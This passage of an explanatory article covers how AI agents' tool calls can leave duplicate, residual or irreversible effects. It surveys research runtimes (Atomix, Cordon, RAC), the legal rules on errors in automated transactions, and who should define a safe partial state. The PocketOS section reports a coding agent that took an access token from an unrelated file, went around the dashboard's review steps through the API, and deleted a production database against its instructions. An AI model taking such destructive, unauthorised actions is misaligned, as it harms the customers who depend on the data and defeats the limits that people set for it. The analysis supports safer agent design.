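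If neither company offers holds, it still helps to book the hotel first, because the agent can cancel it. The agent could then ask the airline for a flight costing no more than €800. The airline would refuse, and the agent would cancel the hotel without having bought a flight.

### Eight ways for effects to go wrong

Trofimov and Novikov describe eight anomalies, patterns of effects that a reliable agent should avoid. The unwanted flight is an example of "uncompensated residue".

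| Anomaly | What goes wrong | What the service must offer to exclude it | What MCP's hints can express |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicated effect | One intended action takes effect twice | A way to recognise repeats | Only that repeating a call is safe, with no key |
| Missing committed effect | The agent completes the task, but a required effect never happened | A reliable answer about the outcome, and joint commitment when there are several effects | Nothing |
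| Orphaned compensation | The agent undoes an action without knowing whether it happened | A way to settle the outcome first, possibly inside the undo tool | Nothing |
| Uncompensated residue | The agent abandons the task, but an effect remains | A way to delay the effect or a compensating action that works | Nothing |
| Premature externalisation | An effect that may not last happens before the task's outcome is settled | A quote, dry run or hold | Nothing |
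| Contaminated speculation | Completed work depends on an effect that the agent later withdraws | Stable identifiers, so that the harness can track what depends on what and delay the final step | Nothing |
| Conflicting externalisation | Two independent agents change the same thing, and the order matters | A statement of which changes commute, or a mediator that puts them in order | Only that the tool may deal with outside entities |
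| Phantom compensation | An outsider's reaction to an effect remains after the agent withdraws the effect | Control over who can see the effect and when | Nothing |

The first three anomalies correspond to the three risky responses to the timed-out payment. The next three concern how an effect relates to the end of its own task, such as when an agent sends a job offer before a manager has approved it and the manager then says no. The last two involve someone outside the task, such as a second coding agent that publishes an incompatible update to the same file.

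The last column applies only to tools that change something, because a tool with an accurate `readOnlyHint` has no effects of its own to duplicate or leave behind. Providers can offer many of the missing capabilities through extra inputs, descriptions or separate tools, but an agent then has to learn each provider's version.

Not every task needs protection from all eight categories of loss of control. For example, a premature booking is acceptable if the agent can reliably cancel it later. Trofimov and Novikov think their categories cover every loss of control that their model can represent, but they haven't proved it. The model leaves out some common problems, such as an agent booking the wrong city or a provider declaring a tool reversible when it isn't.

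### Four limits on what a harness can guarantee

Trofimov and Novikov use these definitions to derive four limits on any harness that can access a service only through ordinary tool calls.

A harness can't resolve every unknown outcome by itself. In the example of the payment that timed out, only the payment company can confirm whether it succeeded. Each of the three risky responses can lead to one of the first three anomalies, and abandoning the task without a refund leaves residue if the payment went through.

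There is also no general way to repair conflicting changes that nobody can undo. Suppose one agent emails every customer that the shop is closed on Monday, and another emails them that it is open. If these were edits to a web page, a program could undo them and reapply them in the right order, but it can't undo sent emails. A third email might clear up the confusion, but someone has to work out that remedy for the particular case. To prevent such conflicts in general, both agents have to go through a mediator that decides the order before anything is sent.

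Compensation also can't undo what other people have done in response to an action. Suppose the supplier whose offer the agent withdrew had already bought steel to make custom parts. Withdrawing the offer changes only the agent's own commitment. The supplier bought the steel from another company, in a transaction that none of the agent's tools controls and that the agent may not know about. Paying the supplier for the loss might be fair, but it wouldn't reverse that purchase.

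The harness can prevent this by holding the offer until the user approves it. But it can't hold everything back in a negotiation, because the agent has to send an offer to find out whether the supplier will accept.

The remaining problem is making several irreversible changes at different services. If the flight and hotel are both non-refundable and the second purchase fails permanently, the agent can neither complete the trip nor undo the first purchase. Changing the order only changes which purchase the user is left with. If only one step is irreversible, the agent can avoid this problem by doing that step last. If two or more are, the services have to guarantee in advance that they will accept the purchases, as in prepare and commit. A hold provides the same guarantee for a limited time, so it helps only if the agent recovers before the hold expires.

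The arguments for the four limits are informal but convincing, because in each case only someone else has the information or control the harness would need. Despite these limits, a harness can prevent many errors if it can identify which tools' calls it can undo and which it has to hold back.

### Atomix: delaying what nobody can undo

Several research groups have built harnesses, often called runtimes, that use such knowledge. MCP doesn't supply most of it, so they need declarations of their own. Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues (2026), in *Atomix*, divide effects into three main classes:

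| Class | When the tool runs | If the agent abandons the task |
|---|---|---|
| Reversible, such as a refundable booking | At once | Atomix runs a compensating action |
| Bufferable, such as a change to a local file | When the task commits | Atomix discards the change |
| Irreversible, such as an email | When the task commits | Atomix never sends it |

To connect a tool to Atomix, a developer writes an adapter, about 17 lines of code that declare the tool's class, the resources it touches, an idempotency key and any compensating action. The tool provider doesn't have to change anything, but the developer may know as little about the service as the volunteer with the invoicing server.

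Atomix also controls the order in which agents' work becomes final. Each transaction *T*, a group of effects that belong together, has a number *e*(*T*). Each resource *r*, such as a customer's order, has a marker *F*(*r*). The program coordinating the agents raises the marker to a number only when all lower-numbered work on that resource has finished. A transaction can commit when

*F*(*r*) ≥ *e*(*T*) for every resource *r* that it read or changed.

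Suppose transaction 1 cancels an order while transaction 2 tries to change its delivery address. Transaction 2 has to wait for transaction 1 to finish. If the cancellation changed the data that transaction 2 had read, Atomix aborts transaction 2 and lets the agent try again with the new data. Transactions on unrelated orders don't have to wait for each other.

Mohammadi and colleagues tested recovery on simulated customer service tasks for a shop, using GPT-4.1. When each tool call had a 30% chance of a fault, Atomix completed 57% of 30 tasks without leftover or duplicate effects. Six other methods completed between 0% and 7%. A method that saves the agent's progress and replays it after a fault completed 53%, which is not significantly different from Atomix's result statistically. Without any faults, Atomix completed six of ten tasks, so the model's own mistakes probably explain many of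 Atomix's failures.

A test with emails showed a clearer advantage over replay. In 500 trials per method, the agent prepared an email for a task that then failed or became invalid:

| Method | Emails sent that should not have been |
|---|---|
| Atomix | 0 |
| Try, confirm or cancel, set up for email | 0 |
| Saved progress and replay | 200 |
| Saga | 400 |
| No safeguard | 500 |
| Atomix with the email tool in the wrong class | 300 |

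Atomix also sent all 500 emails that it should have sent. The try, confirm or cancel method worked equally well, but took about 50 lines of code per tool. Mohammadi and colleagues wrote simplified versions of the competing methods themselves, so the results aren't a ranking of commercial products.

The last row shows how much depends on the declarations. In a separate test with 200 trials for each kind of error, listing too few resources led to 66 conflicts. Putting tools in the wrong class let 17 irreversible effects through, and leaving out compensating actions let 35 through, though with an alert. Listing too many resources caused no errors, because it only makes agents wait more often. Developers who are unsure should therefore err on the side of declaring too much.

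Atomix can commit an invalid task even when the declarations are correct. In another test, it committed all 22 invalid tasks until the developers added a check of the content, and then it committed none. It would therefore book the €1,600 trip unless someone had programmed the budget into such a check. It also can't release two irreversible effects together. If the second keeps failing, Atomix stops and records which effects went out.

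### Cordon: checking the whole task before release

*Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) makes changes to local files in a temporary copy and puts outgoing actions in a queue called an outbox. When the agent has finished, Cordon checks the task as a whole and either makes everything final or discards it.

Tracing data across calls can reveal problems that no single call would show. In one example, an agent investigating an outage reads a log that contains a secret access key, summarises the log, and prepares a message to colleagues. Each step is normal, but the message may reveal the key. Cordon records that the message came from the summary and the summary from the log, so it can block the message even if the key no longer appears in its original form.

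Whoever connects Cordon to an agent framework has to specify what each tool reads and writes, what outside effects it has, and whether it needs approval. Cordon rejects calls that lack this information or records them as outside its protection.

Chen and colleagues tested Cordon on 45 risky tasks. Without protection, the agent carried out the harmful action in all 45. Methods modelled on existing defences stopped 14, detected 5 too late and missed 26. Cordon stopped all 45. However, the researchers built the tasks around five types of risk that Cordon's design addresses, so the result doesn't show how well it would handle other types. Cordon did not noticeably reduce success on two sets of ordinary tasks.

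In another test, an agent was able to continue after Cordon had undone a failed step in all 15 trials, and undoing the step typically took about 4 milliseconds. Two simple resets with the version-control program Git failed every trial, mainly because they left new files behind, and a more thorough reset passed 12. These trials covered only local state, which is much easier to restore than a booking at another company.

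If Cordon crashes while sending an action from the outbox, it may have no record of whether the action took effect. It resends the action only if there is evidence that the first attempt failed. Otherwise, it records the case for someone to investigate or compensate. This avoids duplicates, but the outcome stays unknown until the service reports it.

An outbox also suits messages better than bookings. An agent can usually continue without a reply to an email, but it can't plan a trip if the airline's price and confirmation arrive only after the task has ended. For bookings, the agent needs quotes or holds before it commits.

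### RAC: finding the action that undoes another

*Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that lets tools act immediately and tries to clean up after a failure. RAC logs every call. When a call fails, RAC may retry it or look for an alternative tool. If neither works, it goes through the log backwards and compensates for each completed call.

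To undo a tool call, RAC needs to identify the tool that reverses it and where to find that tool's inputs. For example, undoing `book_flight` requires `cancel_flight` and the booking's confirmation number. The agent's developer can supply this information. A tool provider can also name the compensating tool in `x-compensation-tool`, an annotation that is not one of MCP's standard hints. If nobody has declared a pair, RAC uses a language model to find one.

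The main comparison was with *SagaLLM* (2025), a system that plans the whole task in advance and uses saved inputs, outputs and dependencies to compensate for failed steps. In one task, the agent had to book flights for three people and, because the third booking always failed, cancel the other two. With the model Gemini 2.5 Flash, RAC succeeded in two of three attempts, SagaLLM in one, and two versions of an ordinary agent in none. With the more advanced GPT-5.4, all four systems failed all three attempts, and Perera and colleagues suspect that the model made things up.

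RAC's clearest advantage was its efficiency. On complex problems, it was at least 1.5 to 8 times as efficient as SagaLLM in time and in tokens, the units of text a model processes. In one run without limits, SagaLLM kept making new plans and carried out about 34,000 unnecessary compensations. With real services, each of those could have cancelled something or incurred a fee. The comparison may be unfair, however, because SagaLLM's published code didn't work and Perera and colleagues had to repair it.

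Most of these runs relied on a language model to find the compensation pairs. Pairs written by hand made no clear difference, probably because the test tools had obvious counterparts. A declaration should matter more when the right compensating action is less obvious, such as issuing a credit note for an invoice the customer has already received.

RAC has two gaps that better declarations could reduce. It may retry a payment that timed out even though the payment succeeded, and Trofimov and Novikov note that it has no idempotency mechanism to prevent a duplicate. It also treats a tool without a known compensating action as having no side effects. `email_invoice` has no such action, so RAC could report a complete rollback even though the customer still had the email.

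Perera and colleagues defend this assumption because stopping at every tool without an "undo" would block many harmless operations, such as displaying text. MCP's existing hints allow a better compromise. If a tool has a trustworthy `readOnlyHint`, RAC can skip it during a rollback. If a tool may change something and has no compensating action, RAC can continue but list the call in its report as one whose effects may remain.

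## Who should define a safe partial state

If a harness can't undo a call, it can report what the call left behind, but someone still has to judge whether that state is acceptable. A partial state is safe if people can leave it alone for a stated time without unacceptable loss, and can still finish or cancel the task from there. For example, a hotel room on a twenty-minute hold is in a safe partial state until the hold expires.

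Someone has to decide which half-finished states are acceptable, build the holds and recovery periods that make them reachable, and choose among them when a task stops. Each of these jobs could fall to the service owner, the agent with its harness, or the deployer (the person or organisation that puts the agent to work). A data loss in April 2026 is a useful test case, because one company offered two versions of the same deletion and only one left a safe state.

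### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. It kept the production database its customers relied on in a storage volume at Railway, a cloud hosting company. The AI Incident Database's *Railway API* entry dates the deletion to Friday, 24 April 2026.

*An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, by PocketOS's founder, Crane, describes how Cursor, a coding agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the company's production data. The agent was working in the staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing, when it ran into a credential mismatch and tried to fix it by deleting a volume. It looked for an access token and found one in an unrelated file. Crane had created that token to manage web domains and didn't know that it also permitted deletions. The agent sent a single `volumeDelete`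 request to Railway's API, which required no confirmation, and the production data was gone in nine seconds.

The next morning, drivers arrived to collect cars that the rental companies had no record of. Crane restored a three-month-old backup and helped his customers rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. Some newer customers were missing from the database, though the payment company Stripe kept billing them. Railway then recovered the data. Crane announced the recovery in a post on 27 April, which Tom's Hardware reproduces in *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026).

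*Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Railway's own account by Abdelwahab, confirms that a customer who deleted a volume in Railway's dashboard had 48 hours to undo it, but that the API deleted the volume immediately.

The two accounts differ on the token and the backups. Crane wrote that every Railway token carries full authority. Abdelwahab lists tokens limited to one workspace or project, but concedes that the page for creating them didn't make this choice obvious. Crane wanted a token that restricted which operations a caller could perform, and these narrower tokens only restrict where it can perform them. Crane also believed that deleting the volume had deleted its backups. According to Abdelwahab, the deletion made them look unavailable, and Railway keeps separate off-site copies for disasters. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Crane still had no answer on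 whether the data could be recovered, so PocketOS had to act as though it were lost.

Railway's staff already knew about the difference between the dashboard and the API. On 13 April, in a post that mentions no AI agent, *Postgress volume lost*, antjanlaban (2026) reported deleting the wrong one of two volumes with the same API call and asked for the production data back. A Railway employee replied that the deletion was permanent and that the 48-hour window applied only to the dashboard.

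Railway changed the endpoint after the PocketOS case. Its *Undoable volume deletes, standard SSH, auto-deploy toggle* (1 May 2026) announces that deletions through the API, too, can now be undone for 48 hours.

### What would have changed the outcome

| Change | Who could have made it | Likely result for PocketOS |
|---|---|---|
| A more prominent warning in the API documentation | Railway | The same loss |
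| A token that can only manage domains | Railway, by offering it, and PocketOS, by choosing it | Railway rejects the request |
| Confirmation that an agent can't supply | Railway | The request waits for a person |
| An agent that asks before it deletes anything | Cursor, Anthropic and PocketOS | The agent doesn't send the request |
| A 48-hour recovery period | Railway | An outage until someone restores the volume |
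| A recent backup at another company | PocketOS | An outage and the loss of the newest bookings |

Railway's *Manage Volumes with the Public API* already declared that this call would "permanently delete the volume and all its data". When Crane asked the agent for an explanation, it wrote that it hadn't read Railway's documentation. A model's later account of its own reasons is weak evidence, but nothing suggests that the warning had any effect. An accurate `destructiveHint` wouldn't have helped either, because the agent sent the request with a command-line program instead of an MCP tool, so a host's rules for MCP hints didn't apply.

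A different declaration might have worked. The agent also wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. A preview listing the database on the volume would have corrected that guess, if the agent had requested one. Crane says he would never have stored the token if Railway had told him what the token could do. That warning would have reached a person while he was deciding whether to store the token, so it would have been more likely to work than a sentence in documentation that an agent may skip.

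Caution by the agent would have been enough if it had worked. Cursor's agent had instructions not to run destructive commands unless the user asked, although the rule it quoted was about git, a version-control program. It was also running one of the strongest models then on sale. Crane concludes that instructions to a model are only advice, and that the API and its token system have to enforce the limits. Better instructions would still reduce the number of bad requests, but they would not have helped antjanlaban.

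The recovery period is the only change in the table that would have protected both customers without anyone having to foresee the mistake. Crane contacted Railway's managers within ten minutes, so he would have had almost the full 48 hours left. But the agent deleted the volume on a Friday afternoon, so the recovery period would have ended on Sunday afternoon. PocketOS's customers work on Saturdays and noticed at once. A company that closes for the weekend might not have noticed until Monday, when the data would have been permanently gone.

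### A recovery period that callers couldn't see

Railway's new endpoint also shows why providers need to tell callers about a safe state as well as build one. In August 2026, meirelon reported in *Detached volumes can't be deleted* that the API kept returning `{"volumeDelete": true}` while the volume stayed on the list. The first request had succeeded and the volume was in its 48-hour window, but meirelon tried the command line, the API and several workarounds, and concluded that deletion was broken. Meirelon suggested that a message saying "queued for deletion — retained for 48h" would have made this clear at the first attempt.

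An agent could easily draw the same wrong conclusion, and might then try something more drastic. Other customers had trouble restoring deleted volumes. Railway emails the restoration link, which an agent may not be able to read. In *Attach and detach on a soft-deleted volume didn't work as expected*, a customer attached the deleted volume to a running service instead of using the link. The command reported success, but the customer couldn't get the data back.

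Tool providers outside Railway can hide the window even from a careful agent. Glama reproduces the code of an apparently unofficial MCP server that wraps `volumeDelete`. In June 2026, after Railway's change, the tool still returned only "Volume deleted successfully". Like the volunteer with the invoicing server, its author had written a tool for a service that later changed. This time the change was for the better, but users couldn't learn about it from the tool's response.

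A more useful response from the service owner might look like this:

```json
{
  "volume_id": "vol_81",
  "status": "pending_deletion",
  "restorable_until": "2026-12-07T16:00:00Z",
  "if_nobody_acts": "permanent_deletion",
  "exits": ["restore_volume"],
  "meanwhile": ["database offline", "counts toward storage limit"]
}
```

A third-party server should pass on the entire response. The server on Glama passes on only whether the call succeeded, so it would drop a deadline even if Railway sent one.

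### The case for the service owner

In *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database*, Madden (2026) blames disasters of this kind on tools rather than agents. He argues that managing a database is hard and that people should be able to delegate it without risking all their data. Since version 6.15, the database software made by his company, Prisma, has refused to run its most destructive commands when it detects an agent, until a human consents. Prisma considers this insufficient and wants systems in which nobody can start the catastrophic action at all. It sells such a system, so it has an interest in the argument, but Crane reached a similar view as a customer.

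The owner of a system knows what a call to it sets off. Railway's documentation warned customers that wiping a volume deletes its backups, as Crane points out, but only Railway could establish that PocketOS's data was still recoverable. Similarly, a record's rules determine whether two changes to it give the same result in either order. Trofimov and Novikov argue that the declaration has to be attached to the resource, because instructions to one agent can't bind the others.

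The owner can also enforce a safe partial state on every route to the resource. Railway had built review steps into its dashboard and its own assistant, which stages destructive changes for the user to check, but Cursor's agent bypassed both by calling the API directly. Abdelwahab recommends Railway's official MCP server, which has a fixed set of tools and lets the user choose which projects an agent can reach. The fixed set rules out some actions, but an agent can still use a permitted tool on the wrong volume, and an agent that finds a token can bypass the server altogether. Abdelwahab's claim that the fixed set makes it impossible for an agent to go rogue is therefore too strong. A recovery period protects the data only if Railway applies it at the point where all routes meet.

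Li's experiments support the owner's case on repeated writes. When a check couldn't reveal what had happened, the service's contract accounted for 81% of the explained variance in duplicates.

The weakness of this position is that owners judge safety from their own point of view. For an airline, a task can safely stop after a non-refundable booking, because the seat is sold and the booking will stand without further action. But a traveller who has abandoned the trip loses the fare. If airlines decided which partial states were acceptable, they would have a financial reason to include non-refundable bookings.

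On 13 April, Railway's API still didn't offer a safe state, although the company had the knowledge and means to provide one. This may have been for customers' benefit, as Abdelwahab explains that their deployment scripts relied on the API to carry out requests immediately. But an owner that serves many customers has to pick one behaviour, which may suit some of them badly.

### The case for the agent and its harness

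A task may involve several services, and each of them sees only its own part. Suppose an agent is arranging a trip with a non-refundable flight and a hotel that offers both holds and free cancellation. Each company can leave its side of the trip in one of three states:

| | No hotel | Hotel on hold | Hotel booked |
|---|---|---|---|
| **No flight** | Nothing to do | Becomes "no hotel" when the hold lapses | Fine until free cancellation ends |
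| **Flight on hold** | Becomes "no flight" | Both lapse | Becomes "no flight", with a hotel to cancel |
| **Flight booked** | A flight and nowhere to stay | Becomes "no hotel" when the hold lapses | Finished |

The bottom middle cell is the dangerous one. The airline has confirmed the passenger, and the hotel has a hold that will expire as designed. Neither company has done anything wrong, but if the agent is away for an hour, the traveller is left with a flight and no room. Neither company could have ruled this state out, because neither knows about the other's booking. Five services with three states each would have 3⁵ = 243 combinations, and no owner could list the acceptable ones in advance.

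Trofimov and Novikov therefore judge safety at the level of the whole task. Their term "commit sphere" means the smallest set of effects that must become final together, which here is the flight and the hotel. Atomix and Cordon apply this view by having the harness keep its own record of what each tool does, which requires no changes to any service.

But a harness can't enforce a state that a service doesn't offer, and the harness's own records may be wrong, as Atomix's test with a misclassified email tool showed. The harness is also the party most likely to be offline when a decision is needed. If it runs on the user's laptop and the laptop is shut, the hotel's expiry rule determines what happens to the room.

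A stronger version of this position, which has no known advocate, would let the model decide case by case which states are safe. The PocketOS agent made roughly this kind of decision when it judged that deleting a volume was a reasonable way to fix a credential problem.

### The case for the deployer

How much harm a deletion does depends on what the customer's data is for. Meirelon wanted to remove a leftover volume of about 116 megabytes, which cost two cents a month. PocketOS's volume held the records that rental companies needed to open on Saturday. Both requests used `volumeDelete`, and Railway could not tell from the call how much the data was worth.

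The deployer knows, or can find out, which partial states are safe. Yao and colleagues conclude that people who build applications should configure human approval themselves, because so many hosts and servers leave it to somebody else. On the Model Context Protocol blog, the maintainers and contributors write that a company running its own servers can base firm policy on those servers' hints, while hints from a stranger's server are at best information. Under both arguments, the deployer makes the final decision about how much risk to accept, though neither specifically addresses partial states.

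A deployer can set limits only on dangers it knows about. Crane didn't know what his token allowed, and PocketOS's own most recent usable backup was three months old, a choice that made every other failure worse. Many deployers are small companies or individuals who will accept whatever settings come with the product.

The deployer also isn't always the one harmed. The rental companies and their drivers had no contract with Railway and no say in how PocketOS used its agent. Like an airline, a deployer that weighs only its own losses may therefore accept a partial state that its customers would not.

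### What it costs to offer a way back

Abdelwahab, in *How We Oops-Proofed Infrastructure Deletion on Railway*, describes the work behind the dashboard's 48 hours. In outline, a deletion goes through these steps:

1. The server checks that the user is an administrator and, if the account has two-factor authentication, asks for the second factor.
2. A program writes the planned deletion time into the database and emails the administrators.
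3. The program waits until the 48 hours have passed or someone cancels.
4. If someone cancels, it clears the deletion time and restores the volume. Otherwise, it starts a second program that finds the machine holding the data and destroys it.
5. If a step fails, the program clears the deletion time and reports the error.

The program has to keep its place for two days, even if the computer running it restarts. Railway does this with Temporal, a system that records each step so a program can resume after a crash. A small company without such a system would have to install one or write a simpler version.

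In the code that Abdelwahab published, the function deletes the volume immediately if a request doesn't ask for a delay, or doesn't identify the user and the set of changes it belongs to. Missing information therefore leads to the irreversible outcome, whereas the defaults in MCP's schema are cautious.

At the price meirelon mentioned, keeping a 100-gigabyte volume for two more days would cost roughly a dollar. The inconvenience to customers can be a bigger problem. In *Volume stuck in deletion grace period blocking new deployments*, a customer on the free plan couldn't reinstall a program because the deleted volume still counted towards the storage limit, and Railway offered no way to erase it early. An owner can avoid this by not counting deleted data towards the limit, or by offering immediate erasure as a separate operation that requires a person's approval.

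Whether an owner pays for a recovery period depends on how much of the loss from mistaken deletions it would otherwise bear. Let *n* be the number of deletions a year, *m* the share that are mistakes, *L* the average loss per mistake that a recovery period would prevent, and *C* the yearly cost of the recovery period. The recovery period is worth having if *n* × *m* × *L* is greater than *C*, but an owner that bears only a fraction *s* of the loss gains from building one only if *s* × *n* × *m* × *L* is greater than *C*.

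Suppose customers make 20,000 deletions a year, one in 2,000 is a mistake, and each mistake costs €10,000. A recovery period that costs €30,000 a year would prevent €100,000 in losses. An owner that bears a tenth of those losses through refunds and departing customers would save only €10,000, so it would leave the endpoint as it is. Publicity raises *s*, which may be part of why Railway changed the endpoint within a week of Crane's post but hadn't after antjanlaban's. Railway's costs were also unusually low, because the machinery already existed for the dashboard.

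### A US rule on errors in automated transactions

The law can also raise the owner's share of the loss. Nearly every US state has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), a model law on electronic contracts whose section 10 covers mistakes in automated transactions. Under the West Virginia Legislature's version, *Effect of change or error*, an individual can escape the effect of an error they made while dealing with another person's "electronic agent" if the agent provided no opportunity to prevent or correct the error.

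The term is older than today's AI agents and covers much more than them. The Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout* quotes the definition, which covers any program that acts or responds without a person's review, so it includes an online shop's ordinary checkout.

Suppose a customer types 100 instead of 10, and the shop's program accepts the order at once. The customer can avoid the order if they notify the shop promptly after discovering the mistake, take reasonable steps to return the goods, and haven't used or benefited from them. The shop can't exclude this right in its terms. But if its program had shown the order and asked for confirmation, the general law of mistake would apply instead. A shop can protect itself by adding a preview or a chance to correct the order, which is close to what an agent needs from a service owner.

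It is less clear whether the rule helps when the customer's own AI agent makes the mistake. Stern and Greenwood (2025), in *From Fine Print to Machine Code*, read it as letting customers reverse an AI agent's purchase if the company behind the agent offered no means to prevent or correct the error. The Future of Privacy Forum reads it similarly broadly. West Virginia's wording is narrower, since it requires an error "made by the individual". If someone asks for one mug and their agent orders 100, the individual hasn't made an error in the ordinary sense. The drafters of the model law intended that limit and left a program's own errors to other rules.

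The wording varies between states. Nevada's version, as reproduced in Public.Law's *Effect of change or error*, refers to an error made in dealing with the electronic agent and omits the words "by the individual". This leaves more room to argue that an agent's mistake counts. Stern and Greenwood describe these provisions' practical implications as largely untested.

If section 10 doesn't apply, the customer has to rely on the law of mistake. Stern and Greenwood summarise its main conditions. The mistake must concern a basic assumption of the contract and have a material effect that harms the customer, and the customer must not bear the risk of it. Either the seller must also have had reason to know of the mistake, or enforcing the contract must be unconscionable. A court might find that a customer who uses an agent to shop has accepted the risk of an unusual order.

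The drafters could hardly have foreseen that a customer's agent might approve the shop's confirmation request without telling the customer. On a literal reading of the law, the shop would still have provided the opportunity, and the model's answer would count as confirmation, much as `confirm=true` does on some MCP servers.

The rule would not have helped PocketOS, because it protects only individuals and lets them undo contracts, not deletions. But it shows how a legislature can leave the design of a service to its owner and still penalize the owner for offering no way to undo an action.

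### Dividing the definition

The evidence favours splitting the work between the service owner, the deployer and the harness. A service owner can state how long a partial state lasts, what it becomes if nobody acts, and which calls lead out of it. It has no special authority on whether the result is acceptable, so it shouldn't label the state "safe". The deployer should make that judgement, and the harness should apply it to the combination of states across services.

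Trofimov and Novikov come closest to this view. They want reusable contracts between tools and agents, and call such declarations the "precondition" for a harness's own procedures, not a replacement for them. The deployer's part comes from a different argument, made by Yao and colleagues and on the Model Context Protocol blog, and no single source proposes the full three-way division.

It leads to a simple test. Let *d* be the longest time for which nobody may be there to act, and *A* the set of states the deployer accepts. The harness may leave a task in its current state if:

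- every state that the task would pass through in the time *d*, with nobody acting, belongs to *A*; and
- someone can still finish or withdraw the task when *d* has passed.

The owners supply the expiry times and exits, the deployer supplies *A* and *d*, and the harness does the checking. If a flight is booked and a hotel is on hold for twenty minutes, the harness can pause for ten minutes. It can't wait overnight for the user's approval, because the hold would expire and leave the user with a flight and nowhere to stay. A traveller with friends in the city might add that state to *A*, and the same harness would then allow the overnight wait.

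By this test, Railway's 48-hour window can be too short over a weekend. If an agent deletes a volume at 16:00 on Friday and the staff return at 08:00 on Monday, *d* is 64 hours. Railway would permanently delete the volume before they returned, so the harness should ask a person before deleting it or make a separate backup first. Railway doesn't need to know the company's working hours, as long as it publishes the deadline.

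Third-party providers can fit into this scheme if they say what they don't know. Trofimov and Novikov recommend that a contract distinguish established properties from those that are assumed or unknown. The volunteer could mark the recovery period for invoices as "unknown", and the harness would then have to treat the deletion as permanent. Once the invoicing company publishes the period, the volunteer can mark it as established.

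For deployers who don't want to list states one by one, Trofimov and Novikov define four guarantees, each of which rules out some of their eight anomalies. A deployer could require different ones for different kinds of work:

| Guarantee | What it rules out | Where a deployer might require it |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown-safe | Duplicates, missing effects and blind refunds | Payments |
| Compensation-safe | Leftovers from an abandoned task | Refundable bookings |
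| Speculation-safe | Acting before the task's outcome is settled, and relying on work that is later withdrawn | Job offers |
| Externally mediated | Conflicts with other agents, and outsiders' reactions to withdrawn actions | Public announcements |

The guarantees are limited by what the underlying services support. If the airline offers no holds or refunds, no setting can make a booked flight compensation-safe. The harness can then report that the requirement cannot be met, and the deployer can choose another airline, accept the risk, or have the agent book the flight last.

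Service owners have less to do under this division than it may seem. An airline can keep selling non-refundable tickets as long as it states, in a form that a program can read, that the booking is final and can't be reversed. This takes little work and doesn't require the airline to act against its interests. Recovery periods and holds take more work to provide, and it is reasonable to expect them first where a single call can destroy data that other people depend on. In those cases the owner should also carefully choose what the service does by default when it receives no further instructions, because the harness may have crashed while the deployer is unavailable.
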